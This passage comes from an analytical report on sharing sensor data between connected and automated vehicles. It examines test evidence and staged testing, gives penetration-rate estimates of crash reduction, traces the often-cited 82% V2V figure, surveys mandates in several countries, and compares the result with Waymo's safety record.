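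*Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (Xu, Betz and colleagues, 2025) lists other omissions. Indoor positioning systems do not work on open roads. Laboratory radio links lack the congestion and interference of real traffic. Small testbeds also cannot easily reproduce human drivers, changing road friction, different loads and worn tyres. Scaled cars are good for finding faults in planning and communication software, but a low collision rate on them is weak evidence about the rate on a road.

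### CooperDrive on full-size cars

The most informative full-size test of sharing between cars used no learned policy. Qu and colleagues equipped two Toyota Siennas with LiDAR, satellite positioning and prototype V2V radios, and drove them through a complex urban area. The cars exchanged object lists, and a conventional planner chose a path and a speed limit for each stretch of it, then smoothed the result. Qu and colleagues compared this planner with and without the other car's detections, averaged over all their test scenarios:

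| Measure | Own sensors only | With shared detections |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time-to-collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | 0.312 m/s² | 0.060 m/s² |
| Shortest distance to the conflict zone | 2.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety constraint | 18% | 2% |

In one left turn, the ego vehicle's own sensors detected a hidden car only as it entered the collision zone. With shared sensing, the ego vehicle had the car's position from the start and stopped early. The time from sensing to plan averaged 89 ms across five situations: left and right turns at a crossroads, left and right turns at a T-junction, and crossing a junction with poor visibility.

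This comparison is cleaner than those in most of the simulation studies because only the data changed. It was also a closed-loop test with real radio and real positioning errors. The results are strong evidence that shared detections can give a car several more seconds to react.

There were no collisions in either condition, so these results are not evidence of fewer collisions. Qu and colleagues used the violation rate as a proxy. It counts planning steps, mostly those in which the car entered a conflict zone or came too close to another vehicle, so one bad approach can add many violations. They don't give the number of runs or the speeds.

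Judging by the averages, the cars may have been moving slowly at the critical moments. A car that is 2.01 m from a conflict zone and would reach it in 2.05 s is moving at about 1 m/s, which is walking pace. The two averages may come from different moments, but the required deceleration of 0.312 m/s² is also far gentler than ordinary braking. Tests at 50 km/h would be harder because the same delay and position errors would leave less room.

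The baseline planner was not careful. Without shared data, it approached blocked views and then stopped abruptly. In another test, the car that emerged from the blind spot was the one sending the data, and a second vehicle followed it. A basic safety message would have revealed the first car without shared sensing.

### The missing full-size test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have road-tested full-size cars using a collision-avoidance policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and uses sensor data from other cars.

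| Test | Vehicles | Reinforcement learning | Other cars' sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Two full-size cars | No | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | One-tenth-scale cars | Yes | Yes |
| Beerwerth and colleagues | Three 1:18-scale cars | Yes | No, positions only |
| *DriveZero* | Small full-size fleet | Yes | No |
| *MILER* | Two full-size vehicles | Yes | No |

Learned policies have run on larger numbers of full-size cars, but for purposes other than collision avoidance. In November 2022, researchers put learned controllers on 100 cars on the I-24 motorway in Nashville to smooth traffic. *COIN* (2026), a cooperative policy, has run in simulation and in a small robot demonstration, and its developers name real-world multi-vehicle tests as a next step.

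Tests with roadside sensors are further along. Yang, Taherpour and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, drove a full-size automated car towards a hidden pedestrian dummy. The car stopped when roadside equipment sent a warning, and hit the dummy without one. This shows that the approach can work, but one run of each kind is not enough to estimate a collision rate. The Federal Highway Administration's *Perception Sharing For Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* (2026) reports that shared perception reduced pedestrian collisions by up to 98% in simulations of specific scenarios.

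### A staged test procedure

In *Simulation to Reality*, Klüner, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) compare simulators, small-scale testbeds and full-size vehicles, and find that more realistic tests cost more and carry more risk. A builder should therefore find as many faults as possible in the cheaper stages. The procedure below combines the methods above, and each stage replaces one more simulated part of the system with a real one.

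| Stage | What it adds | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Varied simulation | Random noise, delay, tyre grip and driver behaviour, at junctions the policy has not trained on | Collisions jump when one setting changes slightly, or a careful car without sharing does as well |
| 2. Digital twin | The real control software and a vehicle model fitted to recordings | Collisions rise well above stage 1 from the same starting positions |
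| 3. Scaled cars | Real sensors, radio and several moving vehicles, with walls that block the view | Collisions rise as cars join, or the shield intervenes more often than in the twin |
| 4. One full-size car with virtual traffic | Real brakes, tyres and computing delay | The car stops later than the twin predicted |
| 5. Several full-size cars on a closed track | Real shared sensing, with soft dummies as hidden road users | A smaller time-to-collision than a conventional planner with the same messages, or hard braking when messages stop |
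| 6. Public road, with a safety driver | Real traffic, at first with the policy only recording what it would do | The policy would go where the driver waits, or shared reports often conflict with what the car later detects |

In stages 1 to 5, testers should run each scene under four message conditions: normal, delayed, cut off and false. They should also run a version of the policy trained without messages. If the policy fails a stage, testers should add the recorded conditions to the simulator so that the policy can train on them.

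A policy that completes 30 staged approaches without a collision could still have a true collision rate as high as about 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 collision-free runs. That many runs are feasible at a single junction on a closed track, but not for every combination of speed, weather and hidden road user. Stages 4 and 5 should therefore also record the stopping margin and time-to-collision of every run, which can reveal a problem before the first crash.

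## Estimating the effect in real traffic

At the blind summit, cars that shared LiDAR features had 75% fewer collisions than cars that did not. The reduction on public roads would be much smaller. Parada and colleagues built the scene around hidden oncoming cars and put a second CAV nearby that could help, whereas many real crashes involve no hidden road user and most real cars have no radio for sharing sensor data.

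A rough estimate for real traffic multiplies three numbers:

R = H × C × E

R is the reduction in all crashes. H is the share of crashes in which a hidden hazard mattered. C is the chance that the ego vehicle can receive messages and that someone in a position to report the hazard does so. E is the share of hidden-hazard crashes that a report prevents when the ego vehicle receives it. A staged test sets H and C close to 100%, so the 75% from the summit is an estimate of E alone.

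The calculation below assumes that H is 20% and E is 75%. Their product, 15%, is the most that sharing could achieve under these assumptions if every car had the equipment.

### The chance that someone reports the hazard

C depends on the penetration rate p, the share of vehicles on the road that carry the equipment. Basic safety messages describe only their sender, so the hidden car and the ego vehicle both need radios. If equipped cars are spread evenly through traffic, the chance of that is

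C = p × p = p²

With shared sensing, the ego vehicle still needs a radio, but the report can come from any vehicle with a view of the hazard. Suppose n other vehicles have such a view. Each lacks the equipment with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one can report the hazard in the remaining cases, which gives

C = p × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With p = 4% and n = 5, the chance that at least one bystander can report is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. The ego vehicle has a 4% chance of being able to receive the report, so the chance of both is 0.74%.

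| Penetration rate p | C with basic messages | C with shared sensing, n = 5 | Crash reduction, basic messages | Crash reduction, shared sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16% | 0.74% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 4.1% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 6% | 19% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 48% | 3.8% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 15% |

Shared sensing has its largest relative advantage over basic messages when few cars have radios. It is nearly five times as effective when 4% of cars have them, and about twice as effective at 50%. At 4%, however, it still prevents only one crash in a thousand.

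These reductions are averages over all traffic, including cars without radios, so the reduction for an equipped car is larger. At 4% penetration, an equipped car has an 18% chance of receiving a report when a hidden hazard threatens it, which lowers its crash risk by about 2.8%. At 50% penetration, its crash risk falls by about 15%, close to the maximum.

Five bystanders is also an assumption. In Mohammadisarab and colleagues' highway simulation, half the vehicles were CAVs and an average of 3.4 CAVs detected each vehicle, which suggests that about seven vehicles had a view of it. A country junction at night may have one bystander or none. With one bystander the formula reduces to p², because the bystander is no more likely to carry the equipment than the hidden car is. Shared sensing would then help only with pedestrians and others who never carry a radio.

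Equipped cars also tend to cluster. Suppose 4% of a country's cars have radios, but all of them drive in a fifth of its traffic, where they make up 20% of vehicles. The national value of C with shared sensing is then 2.7%, up from 0.74% if the same cars were spread evenly. A builder would therefore get a larger early benefit by concentrating radios in one city than by spreading the same number across a country.

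At a junction with a roadside unit that has its own sensors, the ego vehicle needs a radio but no bystanders do, so C equals p. At 4% penetration, this is about five times the value with five potential bystanders and no roadside unit.

The same calculation applies to robotaxi fleets that share sensing only among their own cars. If a fleet's cars make up 1% of the traffic around them, the chance that at least one of five bystanders belongs to the fleet is 4.9%, so sharing would cut the fleet's own crashes by about 0.7%.

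### How many crashes involve a hidden hazard

Crash statistics give only an indirect estimate of H. The most useful figures come from *Frequency of Target Crashes for IntelliDrive Safety Systems* (Najm, Koopmann and colleagues, 2010), a study by a US Department of Transportation research centre for NHTSA. The study sorts police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2008, about 5.98 million a year, by what the vehicles were doing just before impact. It then matches each type to the technologies that might help: V2V, radio links to roadside equipment, or onboard radar, cameras and LiDAR.

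Onboard sensors could address about 3.59 million crashes a year, or 60% of the total, and onboard sensors and radio together could address about 5.35 million. Radio might therefore help with 1.76 million crashes, or 29% of the total, that onboard sensors could not address.

This 29% differs from the share of crashes that involve blocked views. It probably includes many junction crashes in which both drivers had a clear view, because Najm and colleagues assumed that the onboard systems of 2010 could do little about crossing traffic. Modern self-driving cars have no trouble detecting a crossing car if nothing is in the way. But the figure leaves out crashes with pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van, because Najm and colleagues assumed that onboard sensors could address all pedestrian crashes.

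The assumed H of 20% is therefore a guess, somewhat below the only related official figure. A better estimate would require investigators to review individual crash reports and record whether a blocked view delayed the driver's reaction and whether anyone else nearby could see the hazard.

### How much a report would help

The 75% for E comes from a single simulated scene, and in *VAST* sharing positions cut crashes at blind junctions by only about half. Neither study compared sharing with a car that always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. E would be much lower against that baseline, and late or lost messages would also lower it.

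One figure based on real driving is also lower. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Risk Analysis Using Crash and Near-Crash Data Finds a 26 Percent Reduction* (2023) summarises a study of recordings from six US regions, which found that a crash with severe injuries was 26% less likely for a connected vehicle than for one that relies on line-of-sight sensors. If E were 26% instead of 75%, the reduction at 50% penetration would fall from 7% to 2.5%. But the study inferred this benefit from recordings of everyday driving and covers only severe crashes, so it may not measure quite the same thing as E.

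The estimated reduction at 50% penetration is sensitive to all of these choices. It is about 1% with H at 10%, E at 50% and one bystander, and about 11% with H at 29%, E at 80% and five bystanders, still far below 75%.

### Where the 82% claim comes from

Papers on connected driving often cite a much larger number. Han and colleagues, for example, write that V2V could "potentially address up to 82% of crashes" in the United States every year. They attribute the estimate to the US Department of Transportation and cite two later works for it, including Kenney's *Dedicated Short-Range Communications (DSRC) Standards in the United States* (2011), an article on radio standards.

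The 82% figure probably goes back to the same 2010 analysis by Najm and colleagues, though it doesn't exactly match any of their main results. They estimated that V2V could address 79% of all crashes and 81% of crashes involving a car or other light vehicle, or 83% of the light-vehicle crashes with roadside radio added. These estimates exclude drivers who were drunk or drowsy. With those drivers included, V2V could address 74% of all crashes.

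In this analysis, a technology can "address" a crash if it is relevant to that type of crash. Najm and colleagues counted nearly every crash between two vehicles as one that V2V could address, including those in which a driver looking at a phone runs into a queue in plain view. They did not estimate how many drivers would react to a warning in time, and they described their aim as finding an "upper limit". They also noted that V2V needs two equipped vehicles. By their numbers, onboard sensors could address about 61% of the same crashes without any radio.

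The wording became stronger as others repeated the estimate. One U.S. Department of Transportation fact sheet stayed close to the original, saying that connected vehicles could potentially address "up to 81 percent of unimpaired vehicle crashes." Another, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle (V2V) Communications for Safety*, made it a research goal to "reduce, mitigate, or prevent" 81% of light-vehicle crashes by unimpaired drivers. When NHTSA announced a proposed V2V rule, its administrator, Mark Rosekind, said the technology could potentially eliminate or reduce the severity of 80% of such crashes, WardsAuto reported. Han and colleagues went back to "address" but left out the limit to unimpaired drivers.

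The U.S. Department of Transportation stated the assumption behind this kind of figure in a similar analysis of roadside systems, where it defined targeted crashes as those a system could eliminate with "100 percent effectiveness and 100 percent deployment". Neither condition holds on any road. Even if V2V prevented every crash it could address, an 82% benefit would fall to 0.13% if only 4% of cars had radios, because both cars need one.

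*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (NHTSA, 2017) proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radios in all new light vehicles. NHTSA estimated the benefit of two warnings that onboard sensors could not easily provide. One tells a driver that crossing traffic makes it unsafe to enter a junction, and the other that an oncoming car makes it unsafe to turn left. If every light vehicle had both, they would prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes a year. That is 8% to 11% of the 5.5 million police-reported crashes a year at the time, and about a tenth to a seventh of the crashes that V2V could address. The warnings would also save 955 to 1,321 lives a year, compared with about 33,000 annual road deaths.

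The estimate above gives a 15% reduction in crashes when every car has the equipment, compared with NHTSA's 8% to 11%. If NHTSA's range is closer to the truth, shared sensing at 50% penetration would prevent about 4% to 5% of crashes instead of 7%. It may prevent somewhat more than that, because a CAV can brake by itself, while NHTSA's warnings went to human drivers, who may ignore them. Another car's sensors can also report pedestrians, whom the two warnings did not protect. The 7% is therefore optimistic but not unreasonable.

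NHTSA estimated these benefits for 2051, thirty years after the rule would have taken effect, and warned that they would be "quite low" in the first several years because few cars would have radios. Under the p² formula, when 10% of cars have radios, only 1% of encounters are between two such cars.

### What cars carry at the end of 2026

The US mandate never took effect. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission reassigned 45 of the 75 MHz it had reserved for vehicle communication to Wi-Fi and the rest to C-V2X, although NHTSA had written its proposal mainly around the older DSRC radios. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications*, 2023). Federal policy has since relied on funding, including $60 million in grants in 2024 for deployments in Arizona, Texas and Utah.

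China is further along, but few of its new cars have the radios. According to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a newspaper report on plans to make the radios compulsory, manufacturers fitted C-V2X to 344,000 new passenger cars in the first half of 2026, 14% more than a year earlier. That was 4.03% of new cars delivered in China. The share of all cars on the road must be lower, because most older cars have no radio. The 4% row in the table above is therefore higher than the current share even in China, which has the most active programme.

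The Chinese standards for these radios have so far been recommendations, and 范 reports that manufacturers saw little reason to pay for a feature that sells fewer cars than a large screen does. A draft national standard published in July 2026 would require a direct C-V2X radio in all new commercial buses, lorries and tractor-trailers from 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that work had also begun on a compulsory standard for vehicles more generally.

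India's plan is broader. A July 2026 government notice would require C-V2X in all new motor vehicles, including motorcycles and scooters, from October 1, 2028. If the plan goes ahead, India would be the first country with a mandate on that scale.

A mandate for new vehicles takes years to spread radios through traffic. If vehicles last 15 years and the total number stays constant, half of India's vehicles would have radios about seven and a half years after the start date, in 2036. Growth in the number of vehicles would bring that date forward, and delays or exemptions would push it back.

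European policy has moved from backing only DSRC to accepting either DSRC or C-V2X, and 范 reports that Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have chosen C-V2X as their next step. Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-test ratings for new cars in Europe, has added to the pressure by defining cooperative safety scenarios. In October 2026, LG Electronics (2026) demonstrated a system aligned with those scenarios on roads in Gangneung, South Korea. It warned of pedestrians and cyclists approaching a junction with a blocked view. The pedestrians took part through a mobile app, so this system also required road users to have their own device.

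China's car-safety rating is also becoming stricter. Its 2027 edition raises the number of C-V2X tests from three to six, and one of them is a blind junction, where the car cannot see a crossing vehicle. However, the car can presumably pass this test if the crossing vehicle just broadcasts its own position.

Most of these radios therefore appear to deliver warnings, not shared sensor data. The functions 范 lists are alerts about a possible rear-end crash, a hidden vehicle, a crashed car or a traffic light, and none involves a car passing on what its own sensors have detected. For cars on sale now, the relevant formula is p², which gives a 0.02% reduction at 4% penetration.

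The alerts also go mainly to drivers. Li Keqiang, chief scientist of China's national innovation centre for connected vehicles, said in October 2026 that services from its vehicle-road-cloud programme should reach production cars that year through apps and dashboard displays. Connecting them to the cars' automated driving systems is planned for 2027.

Shared sensing may come from roadside equipment first. China had installed more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, and its 20 pilot cities have roadside sensors and communication equipment. As calculated above, a roadside unit is more useful than several possible bystanders while few cars are equipped.

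### Driverless cars that already crash less

Shared sensing has to improve on the safety that self-driving cars achieve without it, and the best evidence of that baseline comes from Waymo. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 95%.

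Waymo's own choices affect the result of this comparison, though they are reasonable. The company left out freeways, weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people don't report to the police.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied driverless Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers (1.28 versus 4.06 crashes per million miles,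 according to Smart Cities Dive). Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the reduction for injury crashes alone as 81%, and this is almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The gap varied widely between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of the three cities, at 90%. The two analyses count different crashes. Waymo also compares its cars with people driving in the same busy neighbourhoods, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, where many streets are quieter, and this probably explains part of the disagreement.

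The IIHS result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* also rests on only 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. Chance alone could move that count to between about 49 and 82, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 76%, if the human rate is exact. Other operators don't publish enough mileage data for the same comparison.

No robotaxi operator appears to have published crash results for cars that exchange live sensor data, and Waymo, in explaining its results, attributes none of the reduction to such an exchange. The public evidence suggests that onboard sensing and careful driving can achieve an 82% reduction.

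That leaves fewer crashes for sharing to prevent. At a rate of 0.67 per million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes. Its breakdown by type shows how few of these look like the blind junction:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
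| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |

A hidden road user is most likely to matter in the first four crash types, which accounted for 39 (21%) of Waymo's injury crashes. The 20% assumed for H would be realistic for a car like Waymo's only if almost all 39 involved a hidden hazard, which is unlikely.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. In most of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car, since Teoh and colleagues found that the cars' rate of hitting others from behind was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while their rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower. Shared sensing might prevent a few of these crashes by letting the car brake earlier and more gently, but a following driver who isn't paying attention could still hit it.

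If all 39 crashes had involved a hidden hazard, every hazard had been reported, and the reports had stopped 75% of the crashes, sharing would have prevented about 29 injury crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A developer whose cars are not yet as safe as Waymo's would probably prevent more crashes by improving onboard sensing and speed choice than by adding radios.

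### How many crashes it would take to prove a benefit

A reduction of a few per cent is hard to detect because crashes are rare and their number varies by chance. Suppose two groups of cars drive the same distance, and sharing cuts crashes in one of them by a fraction r. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the group without sharing must have about

N = 7.85 × (1 + 1/(1 − r)) / (ln(1 − r))²

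crashes. For the estimated 7.3% reduction at 50% penetration, this is about 2,860 crashes without sharing and 2,660 with it, or roughly 2,800 in each group. The IIHS study had 64. For the 0.1% reduction at 4% penetration, each group would need nearly 13 million crashes, which is more than the police record in the United States in two years.

Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have 2,860 injury crashes in about 760 million miles. At Waymo's own rate, that many crashes would take 4.3 billion miles, about 16 times the distance its driverless cars had driven by June 2026.

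Comparing cars with and without shared data in the same traffic, instead of comparing whole regions, reduces the required distance. Equipped cars benefit more than traffic as a whole, by about 14.5% at 50% penetration. Counting only crashes in which a hidden hazard mattered also reduces the distance, since sharing can do little about the rest. The table keeps the earlier assumptions (H = 20%, E = 75%, five bystanders) and uses Waymo's injury-crash rate.

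| Comparison at 50% penetration | Expected reduction | Crashes needed without sharing | Miles for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions, one with half its cars equipped | 7.3% | 2,860 | 4.3 billion |
| Cars with and without shared data in the same traffic | 14.5% | 690 | 1.0 billion |
| The same cars, counting only hidden-hazard crashes | 73% | 22 | 160 million |

A large fleet could carry out the last design, although the formula is only approximate for such small counts and a careful trial would plan for twice as many. To sort the crashes fairly, reviewers would have to decide which ones involved a hidden hazard without knowing which cars had shared data. Teoh and colleagues' method of having several people judge each crash report could work here. The operator should choose at random which cars act on shared data and let the others only record it, so that the two groups drive the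 same streets at the same times.

The trial also needs frequent reports, and cars alone would not share enough of them because no fleet makes up half of a city's traffic. Running the trial at junctions with roadside sensors would solve this, because every equipped car there can receive a report even if no other vehicle is equipped.

An operator can gather evidence long before the first crash by having cars record shared data without acting on it. The cars can log each time a report arrived before their own sensors detected the same road user, how many seconds earlier it came, and whether the car then had to brake hard. A few million miles of these logs would replace the assumed bystander count with a measured one and show how often a hidden road user comes close enough to risk a collision.
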